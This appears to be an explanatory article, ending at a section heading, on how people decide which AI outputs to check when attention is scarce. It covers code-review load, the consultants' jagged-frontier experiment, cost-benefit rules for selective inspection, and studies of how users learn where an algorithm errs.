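# Attention allocation in human-AI teams: learning where an algorithm is weak and checking it selectively

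## Limited attention and unevenly reliable algorithms

Attention allocation in human-AI teams is the problem of deciding which of an AI system's outputs a person should check when there is no time to check them all. It arises wherever a system produces drafts, predictions or recommendations and a person is responsible for the result, as when a doctor uses a computed risk score, an editor revises a machine translation, or a programmer works with generated code. Attention here means people's time and effort, and the errors are ordinary mistakes, not attempts by a system to get past its checkers.

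At one mid-sized software company, engineers submit code changes as pull requests. A colleague reads each one and either approves it for the shared code or asks for changes. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about nine in ten pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the pool of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

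The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number approved without comment. Across the company, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI review bots rose from 19% to 84%. It is uncertain whether these changes did harm. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of the total, but He and colleagues warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They leave open the question of how to allocate scarce human attention across AI output.

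A person can accept a system's output as it stands, inspect it, or do the task without the system. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) formally model these options in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worwho inspects an output and finds an error then redoes the task. Inspection therefore takes time even when the output is right, and more time when it is wrong. If checking an output would take as long as doing the task, a worker who checks it saves no time by using the system.

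Some organisations have a blanket policy on human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate between people who see human review as the bottleneck and people who want a human involved in every step of the review. It also quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its coding agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Most teams will end up between the two extremes and have to choose what to check.

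### Terms

A team's attention budget is the time, or number of checks, that its people can spend on an AI system's outputs in a given period. A faster system does not increase this budget. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, criticizes the habit of telling reviewers to be more careful because it "treats attention as a personality trait", when human judgment is limited and somebody has to plan for that.

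Selective inspection means checking some outputs and accepting the rest, based on the expected value of each check. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who checks a draft only if its perceived risk of error exceeds a threshold. The threshold is higher when the queue is long, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the drafts behind it.

To apply such a rule, the reviewer needs to know roughly where the system errs. The error boundary separates the cases the system gets right from those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, write it as a function that labels each input true if the system answers it correctly and false otherwise. The better-known decision boundary divides cases by the system's answer, whether or not that answer is right. Their running example is a classifier that advises a doctor on whether to place a patient in a costly outpatient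 programme. The classifier might be wrong about older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure, and right about everyone else.

The doctor never sees that boundary. She has a reliability map, a set of beliefs about how often the classifier errs on each kind of case. Frequencies work better here than a list of trusted and distrusted cases, because two patients who look alike to the doctor may differ in a feature that only the classifier uses, and it may be right about one and wrong about the other.

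A weak region is a describable group of cases in which the system errs more often than it does overall. A failure mode is a recurring kind of error with a recognisable form or cause. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) compares how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by calling software tools, perform on matched tasks in different languages. The drop in performance relative to English is concentrated in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. Tasks in these languages form a weak region that a user can recognise before reading any output. Part of the cause is a failure mode in which agents do not carefully account for the different ways a name can be written when they call a tool. A reviewer who knows this can check the names first.

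Once the person has decided, every case ends in one of four outcomes, for which Bansal and colleagues have names:

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Successful accept | False accept (overreliance) |
| The person overrides it | False override (underreliance) | True override |

Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting or redoing correct ones. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. In the game Bansal and colleagues used in their experiments, a player gained 4 cents by accepting a right answer, lost 16 cents by accepting a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by overriding, so overriding a right answer forfeited only 4 cents. Inspection is meant to help reviewers override wrong answers they would otherwise accept, but it can also lead them to override right ones.

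### Why average accuracy does not tell a user where to look

Suppose two systems each handle 1,000 cases and get 950 right. The first has scattered errors, at a rate of 5% in every kind of case a user could tell apart. The second has concentrated errors, with all 50 falling within 100 cases that share a visible feature. It is wrong on half of those cases and never wrong elsewhere. Assume a user has time to check 100 cases and notices every error in the cases she checks.

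With the scattered system, she will find about 5 errors and miss about 45, whichever cases she picks. She can check more outputs, accept an error rate near 5%, or avoid using the system for work where that rate is intolerable. With the concentrated system, she can find all 50 errors by accepting 900 outputs unread and checking the other 100. She could also do those 100 tasks herself, since half of the checks would lead to rework anyway.

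This depends on her knowing where the weak region is. If she doesn't and picks her 100 checks at random, she will find about 5 errors in the concentrated system too. Errors in real systems are also less neatly concentrated. If 40 of the 50 errors fell in the weak region and 10 outside it, the error rates would be 40% and about 1%, and spending all 100 checks in the weak region would miss 10 errors. Overall accuracy is 95% in every version of the example. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes an information problem in which users typically see a coarse, global signal of quality but need to know how reliable the system is on the task in front of them.

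### The experiment with management consultants

The current discussion of uneven AI goes back to a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, first reported it as a working paper in September 2023 and was later published in a revised version. The experiment involved 758 people, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. Each consultant belonged to one of two arms, which had different tasks. The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 (the April 2023 version), or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it.

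In one arm, 385 consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, from brainstorming to a press release, all of which pretests had shown to be within GPT-4's abilities. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and received quality grades about 32% higher. (VentureBeat and other outlets reported a gain of 40% in 2023, the figure then in circulation from the working paper.)

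The other 373 consultants had to advise a fictitious company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed and pretested the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without extensive human guidance. The right recommendation came from 84.5% of consultants without AI, 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone, and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the overview, though the difference between the two AI groups is statistically weaker than the difference between either one and the control group. Compared with the control group, consultants with GPT-4 alone spent 18% less time, and those who also had the overview spent 30% less. Graders who did not know the correct answer rated the AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even among the wrong ones.

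AI may improve a professional's performance on one task and damage it on another that seems equally hard, a pattern Dell'Acqua and colleagues called a "jagged technological frontier." The frontier sorts tasks by whether people do better with the system than without it, so it depends on the people as well as the system. It is not quite the same as the boundary between tasks the system gets right and tasks it gets wrong. If every user corrects a wrong draft at a glance, for example, the task may still fall inside the frontier.

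The evidence for harm comes from a single task, as the researchers acknowledge, and they chose it because the model failed at it. The drop of 19 percentage points therefore shows what can happen when skilled people use an AI system for an unsuitable task. It doesn't show how often consultants encounter such tasks. The study tested GPT-4 as of April 2023, so its results also don't show where later models are weak.

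### Whether current models are still uneven

Algorithms are still unevenly reliable, although the gaps have moved. The clearest measurement comes from *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a test of 85 items in which the solver has to keep looking back at an image to do things such as trace a rope through its crossings or count the patches of cloth that match a template. Three human participants averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, solved 10.6% and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and coding at the time, solved 3.5%. Coding agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs scored 24.7% to 50.6%, but often didn't detect when those programs failed.

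The test dates from July 2026, and newer models may well have narrowed the gap. Its designers also made the tasks hard to solve from a single description of the image, so it shows that a leading model can be very weak at some tasks, but not how much ordinary work involves such tasks. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gives a better indication. Its best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 88.4% on 615 business questions, but on 43 of them (7%) none of three frontier models scored above 70%. Even picking the best of the three models' answers to every question would have raised the average only to 92.8%, so consulting a second or third model would still have left many of the hardest questions poorly answered. A list of 43 hard questions doesn't define a weak region that a user could check selectively, because the user would need a description that picks out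 such questions before anyone has graded the answers.

Reliability also varies with language and culture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. The evidence on more recent models is thinner. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, but scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These are modest differences between strong scores, and they concern whole fields, while a user's trouble usually lies in a narrow part of one. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, published in November 2026, the commentator thezvi wrote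 that the successor model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one observer's judgment, but it describes a weakness that a benchmark with clearly stated questions would tend to miss.

### A map, a rule and a checker

The consultants' experiment does not show why so many of them went wrong. A consultant may not have suspected that GPT-4 would do badly on this kind of case. She may have had doubts but decided that reading the interviews closely was not worth the time. Or she may have read them closely and missed the detail that mattered. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. The shorter working times suggest that many consultants did not look hard, but they do not show which explanation applies to any individual.

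A team that wants to catch a system's errors needs a map of its weak regions, a rule for choosing which cases to check, and a checker who notices errors when she sees them. The share of errors caught is the product of how well the team does on each, so a shortfall in one reduces the benefit of the others. In the earlier example of a system with 50 errors concentrated in 100 cases, suppose that the user's map covers half of that weak region, including 25 of the errors. She checks four-fifths of the cases she has marked, which contain about 20 errors, and has a 60% chance of noticing each one. She therefore catches 12 of the 50 errors. Checking every marked case would raise the total to 15, and noticing every error in the cases she already checks would raise it to 20. A complete map, with no other changes, would raise it to 24.

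In practice, teams rarely know these three numbers and may not be able to estimate each one separately from their records. An approval without comment, which became twice as common for the median reviewer at the software company, can come from a careful reader who found nothing wrong or from someone who never opened the file. Having a reviewer is little assurance by itself because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, that person may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the authority to stop it.

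## Which outputs are worth checking

A team with a reliability map still has to decide which outputs to open. Four quantities enter into that decision: the probability that an output is wrong (*p*), the detection probability (*d*), meaning the chance that a person who checks a wrong output notices that it is wrong, the loss from a missed error (*L*), and the cost of the check (*c*). A check changes the result only when the output is wrong and the checker notices, which happens with probability *p* × *d*. Each time it does, it saves *L*. The check therefore pays when

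*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The loss has to be net of the cost of correction. If a missed error costs $60 and fixing it costs $10, finding it saves $50. The cost of the check includes the checker's time and any delay to the work waiting on it. If the checker sometimes rejects correct outputs, the expected loss from those false overrides also belongs on the right-hand side with *c*.

Rearranging the rule gives a break-even error rate of *c* / (*d* × *L*). Only outputs that are wrong more often than this are worth checking.

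### An insurance office

Suppose an insurer uses a system to read 1,000 claim forms a day and calculate the payments. The 100 handwritten claims have an error rate of 30%, and the other 900 contain 20 errors. A check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, and a missed error costs $50. Checking therefore breaks even at an error rate of 2 / (0.8 × 50), or 5%.

| | Claims | Errors | Error rate | Value of a check | Value minus cost |
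|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 100 | 30 | 30% | $12.00 | $10.00 |
| Other | 900 | 20 | 2.2% | $0.89 | −$1.11 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | $2.00 | $0.00 |

A manager who knows only the overall error rate has no reason to prefer checking every claim to checking none. Checking all 1,000 would cost $2,000 and save $2,000 by catching 40 errors. That break-even result combines a net gain of $1,000 on the handwritten claims with a net loss of $1,000 on the others.

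Checking 100 claims at random catches 4 errors, which recovers only the $200 that the checks cost. Checking 100 handwritten claims with the same care catches 24 errors and saves $1,200.

The manager can also use the map to decide how many checks to budget for. Without it, she could not tell whether she had too few reviewers or too many. If her staff had time for only 60 checks, each additional check would save $12 and cost $2, so she should find the time for more. After the hundredth check, the next one would save 89 cents, which is less than it costs.

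Her error rate for handwritten claims does not need to be exact, because checking them is worthwhile unless the true rate is less than a sixth of her estimate. Her decision not to check the other claims is less secure, because an error rate a little over twice her estimate would reverse it. If she never checks any of those claims, she will not find out that the rate is that high, which is one argument for random audits, or checks on randomly chosen cases.

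Whether a case is worth checking depends not only on the error rate but also on how often the clerk would catch an error and how much a missed one would cost. The clerk may struggle with the same handwriting that the system misreads. If she caught fewer than about 13% of the errors in handwritten claims, checking them would lose money despite their 30% error rate. But if a few of the other claims were so large that missing an error cost $500, checking one would be worth $8.89 even at an error rate of 2.2%, well above the cost of the check.

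Sometimes it is better for a person to do the work in a weak region than to check the algorithm's output. After a check, a handwritten claim still has a 6% chance of containing an error. These remaining errors cost an average of $3 per handwritten claim, and the check costs another $2. If a clerk could process the claim correctly from scratch for less than $5, the office should stop using the system for handwritten claims.

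### Ranking cases under a fixed budget

When checks cost different amounts, the team should rank cases by *p* × *d* × *L* / *c*, the expected saving per dollar or minute of checking, and work down the list until the budget runs out or the ratio falls to 1. Suppose the office also receives claims with long medical files. The system gets 60% of them wrong, but a check takes five times as long and costs $10. Each check saves $24, twice as much as a check on a handwritten claim, yet that is only $2.40 per dollar compared with $6. Spending $200 on the medical files would save $480, while spending it on handwriting saves $1,200. (Ranking by ratio can go slightly wrong when one check would use up a large part of the budget, because the last item on the list may not fit.)

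The ranking needs a probability of error for each case and, separately, a loss. Developers sometimes combine the two by training a system to treat one kind of mistake as worse than another, which makes its scores more cautious. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues for keeping them separate in most circumstances. A decision-maker with a calibrated probability, one that matches the actual frequency, can apply the losses afterwards with a cutoff, acting when the probability exceeds the loss from acting needlessly divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from failing to act. In the claims office, a needless check wastes $2. Leaving a wrong claim unchecked costs $38 more on average than checking it, because the check would cost $2 and still miss one error in five. The cutoff is 2 / (2 + 38), or 5%, the same break-even rate as before.

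Keeping probability and loss separate makes it easy to change the policy without retraining the model. If a new regulation raised the loss from a missed error to $200, the cutoff would fall to 1.25% and every claim in the office would be worth checking. Gans worries more that training with weighted mistakes, combined with the usual techniques for keeping a model simple, can pull high and low probabilities towards the middle. Once two groups of cases have nearly the same score, no later choice of cutoff can separate them. His argument depends on how the weighting affects what a system learns, and he allows an exception for people who find it too hard to turn probabilities into decisions. A clerk with a thousand claims, for example, may do better with a plain flag.

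Even a poor ranking can greatly improve the yield of scarce checks. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, studies a two-stage process in which someone screens *K* records cheaply and then verifies at most *B* of them. Only a fraction of the records are informative, and verification reveals which ones. Wrong outputs can play the part of informative records here. You shows that the share of verifications that find one is at most roughly

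base rate + 0.59 × √(*J* × *K* / *B*),

where *J* is the number of bits of information that the screen provides about each record. Suppose a screen provides only a thousandth of a bit. With 1,000 outputs, 100 checks and a base rate of 5%, the hit rate could still rise to almost 11%. For comparison, knowing whether a claim is handwritten provides about 0.06 bits, around a fifth of the uncertainty about whether the claim is wrong, and it raises the hit rate from 5% to 30%.

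Because of the square root, screening four times as many outputs for the same number of checks at most doubles the improvement. The improvement may be even smaller when checks are very scarce. In You's analysis, extra screening brings only logarithmic gains if the screening scores follow a bell curve, because few cases score far above the rest. Large gains require a small group of cases with unusually high scores. The analysis also assumes that verification settles whether a record was informative, but a checker with an 80% chance of detecting an error will approve some of the wrong outputs she opens.

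### What it is worth to see local reliability

The insurance office has two sharply separated groups of claims. In Joshua Gans's economic model of uneven AI, reliability instead varies continuously from one task to the next. Gans compares a user who knows only the system's average reliability with one who can see how reliable it is on the current task.

Gans places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer changes along the line like a random walk, so neighbouring tasks have similar answers and distant ones may have very different ones. The system has the right answer at scattered points. For any task in between, its output is the best estimate from the known points on either side. The density of known points is λ, so the average gap between them is 1/λ.

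The system makes no error at a known point and is least reliable halfway between two neighboring known points. For a task at distance *a* from one end of a gap of length *g*, the error variance, or expected squared error, is *a*(*g* − *a*)/*g*. In a gap of length 8, this rises from 0 at either end to 2 in the middle. The average over the whole gap is *g*/6, which is about 1.33 for a gap of length 8 and 0.33 for a gap of length 2.

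A user's task is more likely to fall in any given long gap than in any given short one, because the long gap takes up more of the line. Similarly, if a 10-metre bridge has one span of 2 metres and one of 8, the average span is 5 metres, but someone standing at a random point on the bridge has an 80% chance of being on the long span. The average length of the span beneath her is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Gans assumes that the known points fall at random along the line (a Poisson process), which makes the average gap a user experiences twice the average gap. The average error variance a user meets is then (2/λ)/6, or 1/(3λ), which is twice the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average gap.

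The user's payoff from relying on the system for a task is 1 − (error variance)/*q*, where *q* is her tolerance for error. High stakes, or outputs that are difficult to verify, make *q* small. Not using the system pays 0. A blind user, who cannot see which tasks are risky, has to accept or reject the system as a whole, and she should adopt it only if

*q* ≥ 1/(3λ).

Suppose *q* is 1/(4λ). A user who plugged in the error variance of an average gap would expect to gain a third of the maximum payoff on each task, but would actually lose a third on average.

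An informed user sees the error variance of each task before she decides, and relies on the system only where it is no greater than *q*. She has no need to accept the tasks in the middle of long gaps in order to get the tasks near known points. Gans's formulas give the following average gains per task, as a share of the maximum:

| Tolerance for error | Blind user | Informed user | Value of seeing local reliability |
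|---|---|---|---|
| Half the adoption threshold | 0 (does not adopt) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| At the threshold | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Twice the threshold | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

At the threshold, the system's successes and failures cancel out for the blind user. The informed user relies on it for about 61% of her tasks, does the rest another way, and gains about 34% of the maximum. Even at half the threshold, where using the system for every task would be a serious mistake, she can pick out enough safe tasks to benefit.

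Better systems have a higher density of known points, λ. Doubling λ has the same effect as doubling the tolerance, so it moves both users down one row of the table. All the gaps shrink in proportion and the experienced gap is still twice the average gap, so reliability remains just as uneven relative to its average. As the system improves, seeing where it is reliable becomes more valuable up to the adoption threshold and less valuable beyond it, because there the blind user gains too and fewer tasks are worth refusing. If users at twice the threshold responded by giving the system more demanding work that halved their tolerance, they would return to the threshold, where local knowledge is worth most.

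Different parts of this result depend on different assumptions. The exposure effect requires only unequal gaps and tasks spread evenly along the line. The factor of two, and so the exact adoption threshold, requires the known points to fall at random. The informed user gains below the threshold only if the system is reliable enough on some tasks and she can refuse the others without penalty. The value of 0.34 depends on all of these assumptions and others, including random-walk answers, a payoff that falls in proportion to the error variance, and a free and exact signal of local reliability. The informed user's advantage shrinks if the signal is noisy and vanishes if it carries no information. Real users have to learn local reliability from experience, which Gans models separately.

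The assumption that tasks are spread evenly is perhaps the model's least realistic. Uneven use can raise or lower exposure to the system's weaknesses. People may use a system mostly for familiar work that it handles well, and would then meet fewer long gaps than the model predicts. The later version of the paper, Gans (2026), *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares the tasks in a public benchmark with the tasks that an organisation actually has. The organisation's losses exceed those on the benchmark exactly when it uses the system most where it performs worst.

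Suppose the insurance system's developer measured its 5% error rate on a benchmark in which 10% of claims were handwritten. With this system, an office where 40% of claims are handwritten would have an error rate of 13.3%, and one with no handwritten claims would have 2.2%. Checking a randomly chosen claim would be worth $5.33 in the first office and $0.89 in the second. Gans recommends that providers report performance by category of task, so that each organisation can weight the figures by its own work. In the new version, the difference between the benchmark's mix of tasks and an organisation's own also determines whether the organisation should study its mix before it commits to a system, and when it should verify outputs afterwards.

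In the original model, a user handles a risky task by doing it without the system. If she can check outputs, she can instead take the system's answer and look for mistakes in it. Whether that is better than doing the task herself depends on how well she checks and how much effort checking takes.

### How hard to check

A checker can skim an output or go through it line by line, so she has some control over the detection probability and the cost of a check. Suppose a clerk in the claims office could raise her detection probability from 80% to 95% by spending $4 worth of time on a claim instead of $2. On a handwritten claim, with an error rate of 30%, the longer check would save an additional 0.3 × 0.15 × $50, or $2.25, slightly more than the extra $2 it costs. If the error rate were 20%, it would save only $1.50 more, and she should stop after the shorter check. On a tight budget, she should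 stop after the shorter check even at the 30% error rate, because spending the $2 on an unchecked handwritten claim would save $12.

In the model of delegation and verification by Huang and colleagues, a worker chooses how much of her work to give to an AI system and how hard to check what comes back. The chance of catching an error starts at zero and rises with effort, but each additional unit of effort adds less than the one before. The cost of checking rises at least in proportion to effort, since a checker finds the obvious mistakes first and may have to redo calculations or consult outside sources to find the others. The net value of checking has the same form as the rule above:

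(system's error rate) × (value of a detected error) × (detection probability) − (cost of checking).

Catching an error is worth the gain from turning a failure into a success, multiplied by the chance that the worker's own attempt succeeds, minus the effort of redoing the task. A worker who is often wrong herself therefore has less reason to look for the system's mistakes. A worker should put more effort into checking only as long as the additional errors she would catch are worth more than the extra effort.

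Depending on her abilities, a worker may do best to work by hand, accept outputs unread or check them. Her payoff is linear in the share of work she delegates, so she does best to delegate all of it or none, and a small change in her abilities can switch which is better.

With the default numbers that Huang and colleagues use for illustration, a worker's improvement at finding errors can lower the share of tasks done correctly. The system succeeds on 65% of tasks and the worker on 75%. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. If the effort of doing a task by hand subtracts 1, she averages 3.5 per task that way, compared with 3.1 if she accepts the system's work unread. She therefore works by hand until she is good enough at finding errors that delegating with checks is worth as much to her. She then switches completely, giving every task to the system and checking each one at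 about three-quarters of the maximum effort. She catches about 35% of the system's errors, and the share of tasks done correctly falls from 75% to 74.1%.

Delegating still makes sense for the worker, because it saves her enough effort to compensate for the extra failures. Her employer is worse off, because it cares more about failures and less about her effort. As her checking improves further, the employer ends up better off than it was originally. The employer's loss therefore occurs when workers are good enough at checking to delegate but not good enough to make up for the system's weaknesses.

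A better system can also lower the share of correct results. Suppose a worker has the same speed but cannot detect any of the system's errors. If the system's success rate is 65%, it is not worth using, and she completes 75% of tasks correctly by hand. If the success rate rises to 70%, accepting the system's work unread gives her 3.8 per task, compared with 3.5 by hand. She then delegates everything, and the share of correct results falls from 75% to 70%.

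Slower workers change their behavior more gradually as their checking ability improves. If doing the task by hand takes 2.5 units of time instead of 1, a worker delegates it to the algorithm however well she can check. Below a certain level of ability, she accepts every output unread. Above it, she starts to check, and her effort rises with her ability from a low level until she catches half of the errors. Beyond that point, better checkers catch more errors with less effort. Time spent checking is therefore an unreliable measure of checking ability, because a short check may come from an expert or from someone who has correctly concluded that she would find nothing.

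The conflict between worker and employer also arises in the claims office. A missed error costs the company $50, but suppose the clerk bears only $5 of that, through complaints and lost bonuses, and all of the effort of checking. For her, checking a handwritten claim is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × $5, or $1.20, which is less than the $2 of effort it takes. Telling her to be more careful doesn't change that calculation. Huang and colleagues consider paying workers for checking when the employer can observe it, and find that this widens the range of abilities at which people delegate and check. Giving workers more of the benefit of success can also help, although a uniform payment affects workers of different abilities differently. In the cases of mistaken belief they consider, a worker who overestimates the system delegates more and does more damage, while one who underestimates it works by hand more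 often and misses some of the gains.

The evidence behind the model is theoretical. To show how an organisation might estimate the model's quantities, Huang and colleagues use one clinician from a data set of chest X-ray diagnoses. A diagnosis counted as a success only if it matched the experts on all 14 possible findings. The clinician succeeded on 44.7% of the 38 cases alone and 39.5% with the system's output, while the system alone succeeded on 36.8%. Working with the system took about a third less time. Huang and colleagues infer from these figures that the clinician caught about 9% of the system's errors, although checking took roughly nine-tenths of the time spent on assisted cases.

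That estimate is very fragile. The percentages correspond to 17, 15 and 14 cases out of 38, so the 9% detection probability comes from a single additional success, and one more would have doubled it. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to connect data to the model and do not claim that it validates the model. The calculation also assumes that a worker who finds an error starts again from scratch, uninfluenced by the wrong answer she has just read. If that answer does influence her, the same data would imply that she noticed more than 9% of the errors but failed to correct some of them.

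### Missing a fault while sampling well

Researchers studied how people divide their attention among machines long before anyone had to review AI outputs. A pilot cannot look at all her instruments at once, so she must decide where to look, for how long and when to look again. Senders, Elkind and colleagues set out a mathematical theory of these choices in a 1966 NASA report, *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, and tested parts of it in the laboratory. The results strongly supported the theory's simple predictions about how often and how long people look at each instrument, and how their eyes move from one to another.

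The report also proposed two extensions, which Senders and colleagues described as untested. In one, the time until the next look depends on the last reading, so an observer might return sooner to a dial that was close to its limit. The other treats attention as a single server with a queue, because an observer can deal with only one source at a time. Queueing theory then gives the probability that two instruments will need attention at once, and shows when the observer has more to watch than she can manage. An AI system that produces outputs faster than people can read them overloads them in the same way.

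An instrument may keep showing a fault until the operator checks it, whereas an unchecked insurance claim results in a payment. The damage from checking late depends on how long a fault lasts and how quickly it does harm. But in both cases, an observer who cannot look everywhere will miss things, even if she divides her attention as well as possible.

A missed fault is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. Psychologists use "complacency" to mean monitoring an automated system too little, usually because the operator trusts it too much. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent amounts to blaming the operator for failing to detect signals (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety investigations). To show that an operator monitored too little, an investigator needs a standard for how much monitoring would have been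 right.

The claims office has such a standard. When its staff use all 100 checks on handwritten claims, they catch 24 errors and miss 26. They had the claim open for 6 of those misses, and an investigator could reasonably ask why they did not notice the error. The other 20 were in the 900 claims that nobody opened. Staff were right to leave those claims unopened, because at $2 a check, opening them all would have cost $1,800 to save $800. If one of those 20 errors led to an angry customer and an inquiry, the fact that a clerk had approved a wrong payment without looking at the claim would not show that she had used her time badly.

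Researchers have tried to apply this kind of standard to actual behaviour. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a flight simulation in which people had several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, so researchers can compare what participants did with the strategy that has the lowest penalty. When its developers applied it to earlier data, they found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty, which a count of missed failures alone could not have shown.

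The best strategy in that model was the same however reliable the automation was, which is surprising because under the checking rule a lower error rate makes a check less valuable. The two are compatible if the loss from a missed failure is so large that checking is worthwhile at any plausible error rate. If a missed error in the claims office cost $5,000, the break-even error rate would be 0.05%, far below the rates for both handwritten and other claims. An office with enough staff would then check everything, but one with time for only 100 checks would still do best to start with the handwritten claims.

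## How users learn where an algorithm fails

The checking rule requires an error rate for each kind of case. An insurer can get these rates by auditing its claims, but most people who work with an AI system have to build their reliability map from the cases they handle. In each case, the user accepts or overrides the system's answer. If she then learns the right answer, she can revise her idea of when the system errs and apply it to the next case.

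### Learning one machine's mistakes

Bansal and colleagues turned this cycle into a game. Objects move along an assembly line, and the player judges whether each one is defective. An AI system called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which gives the right answer but earns nothing. After each round she receives feedback and any winnings. The researchers generated the pattern of defects at random, so players couldn't learn to spot defective objects themselves. They could do well only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

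A player gained 4 cents by accepting a right answer and lost 16 by accepting a wrong one. If she thought an answer had a probability *q* of being right, accepting it was worth 4*q* − 16(1 − *q*) cents on average, which is positive only when *q* is above 80%. She therefore needed to know only whether Marvin's error rate on, say, red squares was above or below 20%.

For each version of the game, the researchers hired 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. At first the workers earned much less than a player who always knew when Marvin was wrong. The gap was widest in rounds where Marvin made a mistake, and it shrank as the workers played.

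The record of one worker shows how she learned. Marvin failed on every small circle, whatever its colour. After accepting a wrong answer about a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles. She went on accepting its answers about small blue circles and lost money on several before she began to override those too. Then she accepted another wrong answer about a small red one. After that she overrode Marvin on every small circle and made no more mistakes. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45. (Bansal and colleagues inferred her rules from her choices, so the late slip with a red circle may have been a lapse of attention.)

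Her first rule was over-fitted. An over-fitted rule misses some of the cases in which the system errs, often because the user has tied the error to an irrelevant detail of the example she saw. An over-generalised rule includes cases that the system gets right. Her rule would have been over-generalised if she had concluded from the first mistake that Marvin failed on all small shapes. A rule can also have both faults. "Small red shapes" would include small red squares, which Marvin gets right, and leave out small blue circles, which Marvin gets wrong.

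The two faults cost different amounts in this game. With her over-fitted rule, she lost 16 cents on each small blue circle. A rule against all small shapes would have cost her only the 4 cents she could have won on each small square. A player who has just lost money and cannot tell which feature was to blame is therefore better off distrusting too many objects at first and narrowing the rule later. Outside the game, a user may never narrow the rule, because users who override an answer often don't find out whether it was right.

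### Which error patterns are easy to learn

Bansal and colleagues varied Marvin's error boundary to see what made it harder to learn. Workers earned more when all the errors fell under one combination of two features, such as "red and square", than when they fell under two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Workers also tended to earn less when more features were visible.

The number of possible rules may explain this. If objects have three features with two values each, there are 12 rules of the form "red and square" and 66 pairs of such rules. With five features, there are 40 rules of that form. Each mistake Marvin makes eliminates some of the possibilities, but the player has to remember earlier mistakes to benefit.

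Noise was a more serious obstacle when Marvin also erred outside its weak region. In versions where it erred on only 85% or 70% of the objects in that region and never outside it, workers still learned, and the share who made the right choice rose towards 100%. In another version, Marvin erred on 85% of the objects in the region and 15% of those outside it, and that share stayed close to 50%.

The payoffs probably added to the difficulty. In that last version, a worker who knew the weak region would have gained only 1 cent on average by accepting an answer outside it (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when there were no errors there. She had less to gain from learning the boundary, and she lost money more often when she acted on it correctly.

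Most real error boundaries have errors on both sides. In the insurance office, where the system gets 30% of handwritten claims wrong, a clerk who checks five of them has a 17% chance of finding no errors. Among the other claims, she would have to check an average of 45 to find one error. A few weeks of good or bad luck could easily mislead her about where the system fails.

A system with predictable errors can be more useful than a more accurate one. Suppose a player knows exactly when a system that is right 90% of the time will err. Under the game's payoffs, she averages 3.6 cents a round by accepting its right answers and overriding its wrong ones. If she uses a system that is right 92% of the time but sees no pattern in its errors, and so accepts every answer, she averages 2.4 cents. That system would need to be 98% accurate to match the first. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers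 consider the shape of the error boundary as well as accuracy when choosing between models, and accept a slightly less accurate model if people can learn its errors more easily.

The game made learning easier than it is in most jobs, because feedback came immediately, the objects had only a few features, and every player knew the penalty for a mistake. But the weak regions were arbitrary, which made them harder to learn than in a field like medicine, where a doctor's knowledge may help her guess where a classifier will fail. Bansal and colleagues also removed the workers who scored in the bottom quarter, to exclude people who were not really trying. Some of those workers may have tried and failed to learn, so the results probably overstate how well people learn where an algorithm fails. The results also come from only about 19 workers in each version of the game.

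### What people infer from other answers

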